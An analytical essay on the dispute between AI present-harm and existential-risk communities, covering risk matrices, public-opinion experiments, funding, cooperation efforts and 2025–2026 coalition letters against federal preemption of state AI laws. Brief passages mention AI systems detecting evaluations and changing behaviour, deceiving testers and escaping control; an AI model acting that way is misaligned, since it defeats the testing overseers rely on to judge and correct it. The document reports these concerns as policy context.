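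Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses AI executives of shifting attention from current harm to potential threats. Yet *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also complained about speculative predictions and said current problems deserved full attention. AI companies evidently disagreed about whether talk of extinction was good for them.

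### Managing both as ordinary risks

In 2023, Sætra and Danaher proposed that people arguing over AI's present harms and its catastrophic risks use the standard tools of risk management to plan for both. They thought the dispute would look strange to professional risk managers. A chemical company's board, if competent, plans to prevent spills this year and also prepares for a future in which nobody will tolerate the company's carbon emissions.

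Sætra and Danaher's main tool is a matrix that plots risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate extinction as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and algorithmic bias as extremely likely but lower in impact. They also discuss people gradually losing control of water and electricity supplies as these come to depend on AI. They call this a somewhat longer-term risk than bias, and it fits between the other two.

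Two principles then guide the response. Proportionality means that the effort put into addressing a risk should reflect its size. Alignment means considering all the risks together so that the responses fit with one another; the term doesn't refer here to the goals of AI systems. Limits on open models may not fit, because they make independent checks for bias harder and, as Richards and colleagues point out, could also get in the way of preventing monopolies. The alignment principle would require weighing those drawbacks before supporting the limits.

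An organisation can respond to each risk in four ways:

- **Tolerate** it, which means acknowledging the risk and doing nothing more for now.
- **Treat** it by making changes that reduce its likelihood or impact. A welfare agency could test its fraud model for bias, or an electricity company could keep manual controls.
- **Transfer** it to someone else, for instance through insurance.
- **Terminate** the activity that causes it. The pause letter asked for a temporary version of this.

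Sætra and Danaher write that transferring a risk is a good option for corporations but not for society. The Dutch tax authority transferred risk in a similar way when it left families to bear the cost of its mistakes. Insuring against extinction would be useless because no one would survive to make a claim.

The method does not assume that both agendas deserve equal effort. Sætra and Danaher accept that people who use it might decide to tolerate the risk of extinction, but it requires those people to say so openly and give their reasons. This is better than telling the other side to stop talking, though the result depends heavily on the numbers people put in.

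### How one probability changes the ranking

In the invented figures below, bias in public services is certain to cost $50 billion over ten years, and losing control of water or electricity would cost $500 billion. Extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, which is eight billion lives at $10 million each, ignoring future generations. Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by impact.

| Risk | Likelihood within ten years | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
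|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | Certain | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Lost control of infrastructure | 5 percent | $500 billion | $25 billion |
| Extinction | 1 in 10 million | $80 quadrillion | $8 billion |

Bias has the largest expected loss and extinction the smallest. If the chance of losing control of infrastructure is 15 percent instead of 5, its expected loss rises to $75 billion and overtakes that of bias. If instead the chance of extinction is one in a million, its expected loss is $80 billion and it ranks first. The expected losses from extinction and bias are equal when the chance of extinction is about one in 1.6 million, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely.

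Many of the people worried about extinction think it far more likely than one in a million. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. With 5 percent in the table, the expected loss is $4 quadrillion, 80,000 times the figure for bias, and the other rows hardly matter.

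Richards and colleagues compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes preventing it the top priority and ends the debate. They note that people don't set priorities this way, since societies spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes. But governments can take an extinction risk seriously in proportion to its likelihood. For example, they pay for telescopes to look for dangerous asteroids without abandoning road safety.

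Risk managers also ask how much further they could reduce a risk. Taking this into account makes the problem less severe but doesn't remove it. Suppose a $100 million programme would cut the cost of bias by a tenth, or $5 billion. On the figures above, a programme of the same price aimed at extinction would do as much good if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 16 million. It is easy to claim, or to deny, that almost any project would have so small an effect. A funder could at least check whether the bias programme had worked.

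*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes dismissing long-range forecasts that people hold with low confidence. This would stop extinction from dominating calculations of risk, but only by treating an unknown probability as zero. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price argues instead that the greater a possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. That is a good argument against ignoring extinction, but it is little help in deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

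Experts cannot settle the matter either. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and LeCun assess the risks so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. The matrix at least shows where people disagree. Two people may find, for example, that they agree on every cell except the likelihood of extinction.

### Who decides what to measure

An analyst also chooses the rows of a matrix. If she lists bias in hiring, lending, policing and welfare separately, each looks smaller than it would in a single row called "discrimination". She also has to decide how many wrongful accusations are as bad as one death. The total doesn't show who suffers the losses, so a $50 billion loss spread thinly over a whole population looks the same as $50 billion taken from poor families.

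*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If so, a matrix that scores each risk separately understates present harms.

Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that focusing on certain risks favours certain perspectives, and that some people see any attempt to measure risks objectively as political. For people who hold this view, taking part in the discussion may be worth less than it appears, because merely agreeing to include extinction in the risk matrix could help to legitimise a future they don't want.

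Sætra and Danaher also suspect that some people, such as Bender, Gebru and the writer Émile Torres, would not sit down to agree on a risk matrix. Bender had said that people worried about existential risk were "not natural allies" of those working on real, short-term harms, and had accused them of "ridiculous distraction tactics". Gebru and Torres had linked the preoccupation with extinction to an ideology grounded in eugenics.

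This is a serious limitation, because these were some of the best-known critics in the dispute. The method suits people who already trust one another's motives but disagree about the size of the risks. It could still help officials who have to divide a budget, whether or not the two communities are talking to each other.

### Evidence on public attention

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest direct test of the distraction claim. Their three online experiments involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice.

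Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

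The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risks, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows the results for those ratings. The p-values are adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. A low value means chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

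| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
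| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. This result did not recur in the third study. The simple average of the two studies' results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a small effect even if real. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

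The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the case against crowding out when it says that headlines about existential risk clearly increased concern about immediate harms. The increase was significant in the first study but weaker in the third. A commenter on the post also pointed out that the experiments tested only whether concern about extinction distracts people from present harms, not the reverse.

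A bigger problem is that separate ratings don't force a choice. People readily agree that several things are important, and someone can give both kinds of harm nine out of ten. In a July 2023 YouGov poll described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement. That doesn't show how many would put extinction risk ahead of rules against biased hiring software if a legislature had time for only one. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes, which comes closer to a forced choice, but their article tests the distraction claim with the separate ratings. They also measured the effect of a few headlines, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage.

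The participants also rated existential risks about as high in impact as immediate ones. Sætra and Danaher had tentatively rated extinction's impact higher, though they said a proper assessment might place the risks very differently. People filling in a matrix may therefore disagree about impact as well as likelihood.

Daniel Friedrich had run a much smaller survey in 2023, as a four-week project for a course on AI governance. He asked 82 people, mostly or entirely students, about AI safety and about bias, and varied which subject came first. Those asked about safety first supported policies against bias more strongly (a standardised effect of 0.23). The order made no significant difference to how important they thought bias was or to their support for research on it. Asking about bias first had no significant effect on their views about safety.

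This is weak evidence of a positive effect. With three measures and two possible directions, Friedrich had six chances to find an effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26 percent. He also found that respondents who were more concerned about safety tended to be more concerned about bias, with a correlation of 0.28, although with only 82 respondents the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47.

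Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the catastrophic-risk side, published a review of real-world indicators in late 2023. He compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for 14 topics, advocates and organisations associated with present harms, using data from January 2022 onwards and adjusting for general interest in AI.

For ten of the 14, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Only the advocate and the organisation clearly gained, possibly because journalists writing about extinction wanted a critic to quote, which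 made the critics better known without helping their causes as much. Bender and other critics also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during the surge of coverage as before it.

Grunewald admits that his statistical model is inaccurate, because other events could have affected both kinds of search. Given his results, interest in present harms is unlikely to have collapsed, but it could still have been moderately lower than it would otherwise have been.

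Later work suggests that extinction did not dominate public attention as much as the critics feared. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that journalists focus more than academic researchers on tangible social consequences, such as misinformation and misuse. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. People became more concerned when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners worried about catastrophe may therefore advance their own cause by talking about present harms.

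### Evidence on legislators' time

Public opinion matters less to the distraction claim if a few lobbyists and officials decide what legislators discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

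Grunewald did consider policy, pointing out that President Biden's October 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers, and that members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights that year. The Bletchley summit was better evidence for the critics, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald thought this was reasonable for an international meeting, because extinction is necessarily a global problem, while countries can deal with bias in their own laws. Even so, a two-day summit on frontier AI leaves ministers less time to work on domestic bills.

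Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, set out the distraction claim as a formal argument and found most of its premises unsupported. One premise is that talk of existential risk makes politicians concentrate on future AI. They replied that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They accepted that legislators could in theory write rules that apply only once AI reaches certain capabilities, but thought the evidence so far was against this happening.

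The evidence about politicians' priorities soon went out of date. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models, while Colorado weakened its law on the use of AI in important decisions.

The critics predicted this pattern, but it doesn't show that concern about extinction crowded out action on present harms. Colorado's law might well have faced the same lawsuits if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test, which nobody seems to have done, would compare states that debated a bill on frontier AI with similar states that did not, to see whether the first group then passed fewer laws on discrimination or surveillance.

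*Regulating AI* (2026) offers some evidence about what state legislators discuss by comparing reports by state AI committees with a sample of research papers on how people interact with computers. Misinformation appeared in 44 percent of the committee reports. None of them addressed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human values, although 48 percent of the research papers did. Extinction clearly did not dominate these committees' work, but a report can cover many subjects, while a legislature has time to pass only a few bills, so one concern could still crowd out another in legislation.

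Discussion of loss of control over AI has grown in Congress from a low level. According to an advocate's count in *Best practices already exist*, 39 members, about 7 percent of Congress, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. The count doesn't show whether those members said less about present harms as a result.

When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared in 2025, Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written one of the best-known criticisms of the extinction statement, said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction. He distinguished between distracting individuals, which the paper had tested, and distracting the coalitions that influence policy, which it had not. He thought neither fear had come true. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's executive order,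 even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

His change of mind carries some weight because it went against his earlier position, but it came before most of the state laws on frontier models. Not everyone agreed with him. In a position paper published that September, AlgorithmWatch said it took long-term risks seriously but objected to the "outsized attention" given to artificial general intelligence when existing models already needed urgent governance.

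### Evidence on money and researchers

Grunewald also checked the grants that two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, made to three organisations working on present harms. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the surge of interest in extinction, it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford also increased its annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. In November, ten philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say when they would spend it.

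These grants suggest that funding did not collapse immediately. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these may have been decided before the extinction statement, and Ford and MacArthur were already committed to this kind of work. Any money the extinction debate diverted probably came from funders who had not yet committed to either cause, and they would not appear in Grunewald's figures. A fuller test would compare all spending on AI's social effects, including by governments and companies, with earlier trends.

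A loss of funding would also be the easiest loss to avoid. A government can give each agenda a protected budget, or make AI companies pay for audits, so that a new grant for research on loss of control does not reduce the money for studying welfare algorithms. It cannot increase the number of experienced researchers as quickly.

Almost nobody has measured whether concern about extinction draws researchers away from present harms. *Brainrot* (2026) looks at why companies and academics study some risks of generative AI and neglect others, such as addiction and the loss of skills. It suggests that they favour risks that are covered by regulation, affect profits or are easy to identify. If so, discrimination is somewhat less likely to be neglected, because it is illegal in many settings and auditors can count it. The paper leaves these explanations for others to test, and does not estimate the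 effect of the extinction debate.

The founder of ML4Good, a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety, says in *Best practices already exist* that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field. To learn whether work on present harms lost people as a result, someone would have to ask what those alumni would have done otherwise. A person who gave up a doctorate on medical bias would be a loss to that work, but one who left a job in advertising would not.

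Crowding out also seems more likely in some professions than in others. Few biologists who test whether a model can help make a pathogen would otherwise have audited hiring software. Machine learning researchers could more easily do either kind of work. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be such trade-offs, since cleaning biased or toxic material out of training data could be a priority for reducing present harms but useless for preventing extinction. A researcher who spends a year cleaning data cannot spend the same year learning to detect a system that deceives its testers.

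## Cooperating without agreeing about the risks

People who study different harms can back the same policy without first settling which harm is worse. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties agree on what to do without settling their reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how people in legal disputes who disagree about a principle look for agreement on something more specific. For instance, two judges with different theories of free speech may both conclude that a city cannot ban a certain march.

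People can also agree on an abstract principle and leave the particulars open. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples, and considers such principles crucial to making a constitution. Abstract principles are less useful to an auditor, who has to know what counts as a violation.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that people with near-term and long-term concerns about AI cooperate without first resolving their disagreement. Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Maas worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They set two conditions. The disagreement must be hard to resolve, and there must be an urgent practical problem that both sides want to address. The dispute over losing control of AI clearly met the first condition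 in 2023. Whether the second was met depends on how urgent AI policy is, and Stix and Maas admit that some people would say it can wait.

Stix and Maas wanted cooperation partly because officials might otherwise treat researchers as rival interest groups and discount them all. Their best historical example is the campaign against anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Technical and social scientists kept to a few concrete policy goals, won over important officials, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Their example of failure is nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between two leading figures in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature. These cases make the argument plausible, but Stix and Maas chose them as illustrations, and the 1972 treaty also depended on both governments wanting it.

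### When the reasons change the rule

Military AI is the area where Stix and Maas could already point to years of joint work, by activists, lawyers and organisations such as the Future of Life Institute. An agreement might hold there because people with different fears can support the same rule. Suppose a treaty required a person to approve every strike. One supporter might fear that software will mistake a farmer for a soldier, and another that armies will give control of lethal force to systems they cannot call back. Both would want the person to have time to examine each strike and the authority to refuse it.

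An agreement about publishing AI research is more likely to break. Stix and Maas thought both groups could support more caution about work that others might misuse, some because of crime and misinformation and others because of the long-term risks of developing advanced systems in the open. They could all sign a statement asking researchers to think before they publish. But a laboratory that has just trained a powerful model has to decide whether to release its weights. That decision raises the conflict over open models again, because releasing the weights lets outsiders check for bias but gives up control of the copies. A rule on publication has to choose between these aims, and the choice depends on the signatories' reasons for wanting caution, which they had agreed to leave aside.

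Stix and Maas foresaw this problem. They warn that an agreement can be brittle because nobody has worked out its limits in advance. It can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the two sides may settle on a phrase such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without changing what any developer does. They advise agreeing on something as definite as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

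### The working group at the Institute for Advanced Study

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Alondra Nelson is a professor, convened researchers and policy specialists with very different views of AI's risks. Twenty-one of them responded to a government request for comments on 12 June 2023, within two weeks of the extinction statement. Their response, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Policy for AI* (2023), made fairly definite proposals.

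Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury, who audit algorithms, signed it, as did Solon Barocas, who studies how algorithms discriminate. So did Samuel Bowman, who works on aligning language models, and Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which focuses on advanced systems. They all signed in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers.

The group wanted companies to evaluate their systems before and after release, and listed bias, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and misuse together as things to test for. Companies often forbid audits in their terms of use, so the group asked the government to scrutinise those clauses and to consider legal protection for researchers who audit in good faith. It suggested a board, like the one that oversees American accounting firms, to check auditors' qualifications and help with conflicts of interest. It also suggested that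 an agency buying an AI system could hire an independent evaluator at the same time, which would fund the evaluation.

Most of these measures determine who may examine a system and what happens to the findings. A researcher looking for racial bias needs the same protection from lawsuits as one looking for signs of deception, so neither has to persuade the other that her problem matters more. The group postponed the argument over which risks matter more by recommending that researchers and policymakers draw up a list of risks together and keep revising it.

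The submission also includes a warning more typical of the catastrophic-risk agenda, that highly capable systems are increasingly able to detect what an evaluation is testing for and change their behaviour accordingly. The same document treats present harms as equally deserving of urgent federal attention, and both the safety researchers and Raji, Chowdhury and Barocas signed it.

But the group did not settle who should get a copy of a powerful model. It said open-source practices required "a broader conversation" and that the danger of catastrophic harm might justify restricting access to a smaller set of trusted people. It issued separate recommendations on open models in March 2024.

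In September 2023, 17 members of the AI Policy and Governance Working Group wrote to the United Nations, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Janet Haven, the head of Data & Society. *Recommendations to the United Nations on Global AI Governance* (2023) advises the UN to use existing bodies where it can, and to create a new one only after identifying the gap it would fill. It suggests a system modelled on civil aviation, in which an international organisation sets minimum safety standards and audits whether countries comply. The paper leaves the content of those standards open and lets each country choose its own thresholds for fairness and safety. It is therefore much closer than the June submission to the vague agreement that Stix and Maas warned about.

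The group also held public events, including *Steering AI for the Public Good* on 6 June, where Nelson talked with Sorelle Friedler and Miranda Bogen, who work on algorithmic fairness; William Isaac of Google DeepMind; and Brian Christian, whose book *The Alignment Problem* covers both biased algorithms and the control of future machines. The Institute for Advanced Study's *AI Policy and Governance Working Group* records the event, and its membership list, from 2024 or later, includes Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation released the extinction statement. The panel was a public conversation across the two fields, but among people already willing to work together.

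### Two days at Stanford

The workshop on sociotechnical AI safety, held at Stanford on 16 and 17 November, was a research meeting and did not try to produce recommendations for a government. Two Stanford centres and Seth Lazar's laboratory at the Australian National University hosted it. Safety researchers and people from the FATE community attended, and the speakers came from universities and organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

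Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, opened with a study of the AI safety community. According to Valenzuela and Harding, she described how it sustains itself through online forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and stressed its close ties to effective altruism. She thought the FATE community could learn from the safety community's skill at recruiting and organising. The discussion of her talk also covered the differences within each community, including safety researchers' disagreements about concepts and priorities.

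Participants agreed most clearly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they widely saw as a limited way to make AI serve human interests. Many also thought it came too late in a model's development. In this method, people compare a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the second model then guides further training of the first. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI pointed out that this assumes people's preferences stay the same over time and across contexts. Companies also keep most of these second models secret, so outsiders cannot check them.

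This was useful common ground because each community had its own reason to care. If the people giving feedback are unrepresentative, the model may become less useful to groups they leave out. If their preferences are a poor guide to what people want, a more capable system may become very good at doing the wrong thing. Studying either problem requires information from inside the companies, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford showed how little of it outsiders had. His team had rated developers on 100 measures of transparency and found that none disclosed how its main model was affecting the people and places where it was used.

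The participants disagreed about who should decide how AI behaves, and some thought that formal models oversimplified social problems. Computer scientists often reduce intersectionality, the way disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine, to a narrow definition that misses much of the harm. The participants still agreed that simulations had some role in studying AI's social risks.

Shalaleh Rismani of the Mila institute in Montreal proposed borrowing a method from safety engineering. An analyst lists the losses she wants to prevent, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and looks for actions that could lead to those losses. The method can include people and institutions as well as software, which suits both communities. But the analyst must already know which losses matter, which is hard with an open-ended chatbot. She must also have some control over the system, and people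 worried about catastrophe doubt that she would.

The workshop produced no joint policy. Its participants concluded that more kinds of people should work on AI safety, and the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* reports that Lazar and others were planning further events. None of the speakers in either account came from the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute, and neither Bender nor Gebru spoke, so the November workshop did not feature the people who had argued most publicly in the spring.

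### The statement from Britain's academies

Two weeks before the workshop, the British Academy, the Royal Society, the Academy of Medical Sciences and the Royal Academy of Engineering issued a shorter joint text, prompted by the Bletchley summit. They called for systems to address both AI's immediate effects on people's lives and longer-term concerns about existential risk. They wanted experts from the humanities and social sciences to take part alongside scientists and engineers, and the public to have a say from the start.

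The academies leaned towards the present-harm agenda. They wrote that longer-term risks were important but that near-term ones "must be addressed", partly because they could erode trust and discourage people from adopting useful technology. An accelerationist could accept that last reason. Because the four academies cover most of British scholarship, their statement helped make concern about both kinds of risk respectable. However, it proposed no rules, so no one had to give anything up to sign it.

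### Two camps as a self-fulfilling prophecy

Bristow and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2023, a month after the workshop, and revised it the following September. They feared that people would start to behave as if they belonged to two camps because everyone kept saying they did. Political scientists call it "ideological sorting" when people's opinions fall into mutually exclusive bundles, so that you can infer the rest of someone's views from one of them. The more sorted a community is, the easier it is to stereotype people and the harder it is for anyone with mixed views to be heard.

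Sorting also removes people who could explain each side to the other. A researcher who audits hiring software and also worries about losing control of AI can tell fellow auditors, who have some reason to believe her, that the worry is sincere. If she feels she must choose a side, both groups lose someone who could credibly speak for them to the other. Bristow and colleagues point to climate change and COVID-19 as problems that became harder to solve once opinion divided along political lines. They saw some hope for AI because, in 2024, the left and the right each included people who took loss of control seriously and people who did not.

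They make five recommendations, each with examples:

1. Build institutions that cover both concerns by giving them to different teams. Their example is a plan by Danielle Allen and colleagues at Harvard to govern AI by strengthening existing agencies and rules.
2. Bring people from many backgrounds into joint projects. They cite the working group at the Institute for Advanced Study, and open letters that sought restrictions on deepfakes and legal protection for independent evaluators.
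3. Test disputed claims wherever evidence could settle them. Their examples include studies of whether the agendas compete for attention and attempts to measure how far AI increases the risk of bioterrorism.
4. Be a "surprising validator", meaning someone who publicly agrees with the other side or criticises their own. An ethics researcher might concede that not all the excitement about AI is snake oil, and a safety researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss harms short of extinction.
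5. Where appropriate, develop democratic processes for governing AI. They mention the Alignment Assemblies run by the Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that helped Anthropic collect principles from the public.

The first recommendation depends least on goodwill. A government can have one office for discrimination and another for dangerous capabilities even if their staff never speak, though someone must still divide the budget between them. The third recommendation can help with questions such as whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but no experiment can measure the chance that an AI system nobody has built yet will escape control.

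Being a surprising validator, someone who publicly agrees with the other side, demands the most of individuals. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references, including the first seven, partly to protect the people involved. They also left out the names of everyone who had commented on the paper, because the subject was sensitive. If people could not safely be thanked even in a paper about cooperation, publicly agreeing with the other side was probably hard too.

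They nevertheless believed most people would support cooperation if it came with reasonable concessions, though they offered no survey evidence. Some ethics researchers had asked for an admission that talk of extinction benefits technology companies. Such an admission suits an incompletely theorized agreement well, because someone worried about extinction can make it without changing her mind about the risk. Bristow and colleagues admit this themselves. The admission would mean more if it also changed what people did, for instance if a campaigner who made it then refused to issue joint statements with AI executives.

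According to Bristow and colleagues, people worried about catastrophe had their own complaint, that critics called them alarmists or compared them to a religion without answering their arguments. Each side could fairly ask the other to respond to what it had said.

### An appeal to people who wanted regulation

By 2024 technology companies had organised against regulation of either kind, which gave the two camps a more practical reason to cooperate. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argued that "doomers" and "ethicists" were helping lobbyists by attacking each other. They quoted a venture capitalist's manifesto that listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together under the heading "The Enemy". Both authors worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Toner had signed both of the Princeton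 group's submissions in 2023.

Arnold and Toner proposed six areas in which each side could get something it wanted for its own reasons: expertise in government, better measurement of AI systems, independent audits, disclosure, incident tracking and liability. The last four were familiar from the proposals of 2023. The two sides are less likely to disagree about the purpose of the first two. An agency that cannot afford engineers will struggle to investigate either a biased benefits system or a dangerous model. Better measurement would also help both sides, although someone would still have to decide what to measure first. Arnold and Toner point out that few tests give results other researchers can reproduce, which lets companies advertise whichever scores look best.

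Arnold and Toner's claim that the feud held back regulation is harder to assess. Dozens of AI bills had stalled in Congress, but most bills stall. Arnold and Toner also accept that regulating AI over the industry's objections was always going to be difficult, so a united campaign might have failed too.

### Defending state laws together

In May 2025, a House committee gave the two communities something to oppose together when it approved a provision in a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law is called pre-emption, and this was an extreme form because it would have replaced the blocked laws with almost nothing.

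On 19 May, the advocacy group Demand Progress and more than 140 other organisations asked House leaders to reject the proposed federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). Data & Society and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute signed the letter. So did Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on both everyday harms and the risks of advanced AI. The letter, published by the National Consumer Law Center as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), mostly describes present harms such as biased medical decisions and sexual deepfakes, but it also mentions cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons.

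The signatories wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the bill but were united against the moratorium. This incompletely theorized agreement held because it required so little of them. Nobody had to design an audit or decide who should get a model's weights. Each group also had something of its own to protect, because the moratorium would have blocked both Colorado's law on the use of AI in important decisions and the frontier AI laws that California and New York later passed.

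| Date in 2025 | What the letter opposed | Organisations | Signers concerned mainly with present harms | Signers that also campaign on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | More than 140 | Distributed AI Research Institute, Data & Society | Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| 21 May | The same moratorium | 77 | Common Sense Media, Fairplay | Encode AI |
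| 19 November | A ban on state AI laws in a defence bill | More than 250 | AI Now Institute, Distributed AI Research Institute, Data & Society | Encode AI, The Alliance for Secure AI |

Common Sense Media (2025) announced the second of these letters, which it led with Encode and two other groups that campaign for young people. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) gives the number of organizations that signed the third.

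The alliance was lopsided, however. Neither the Center for AI Safety nor the Future of Life Institute signed the letters of 19 May or 19 November, and Encode had begun as a campaign against biased algorithms. Most of the organisations that connected the two agendas had already been comfortable with both. Americans for Responsible Innovation did not sign the November letter, but this does not show that it had changed its mind, since organisations often campaign separately.

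The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The letters may have helped, but so many others objected that it is impossible to say how much. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) describes a backlash from both Republican and Democratic states. More than 50 civil rights organisations sent senators their own letter in June.

### What to accept in exchange

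Opponents of a moratorium could still support or oppose a federal law that offered something in return for overriding state laws. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe might accept the loss of some state laws on hiring or housing to get strict national rules on frontier models. A civil rights group would lose laws its members use and gain little in that exchange. Whether such a bargain is a good one depends on the reasons that the May letter left unsettled.

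In July 2025, many of the organisations on the present-harm side told President Trump, in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), that there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium". In the weeks before the Senate vote, Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* had warned against a weak national standard written by the industry. It named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a cause for concern even though he also opposed the moratorium.

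In December, a coalition that wanted federal protection for AI whistleblowers refused to accept it in exchange for the pre-emption of state AI laws. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), it argued that employees would have little left to report if Congress had abolished the laws their company was breaking. This argument applies to both present harms and catastrophic risks. A worker who finds that her employer has hidden a dangerous test result needs a law against hiding it, just as one who finds that its software rejects disabled applicants needs a law against discrimination.

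The policy writer Anton Leicht took the opposite view in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. He argued that safety advocates should make a deal with accelerationists on pre-emption, because both groups understood the technology and both would lose influence as AI became an issue in ordinary politics. This would be a different incompletely theorized agreement, between people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous but agree that it is important. Safety advocates who took his advice would leave their partners in the May letter to defend state laws without them.

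In June 2026, more than 130 organisations, including unions and consumer groups, opposed a bill to pre-empt state AI laws from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. Trahan's outline that November partly met their objection, as it would preserve stronger state laws.

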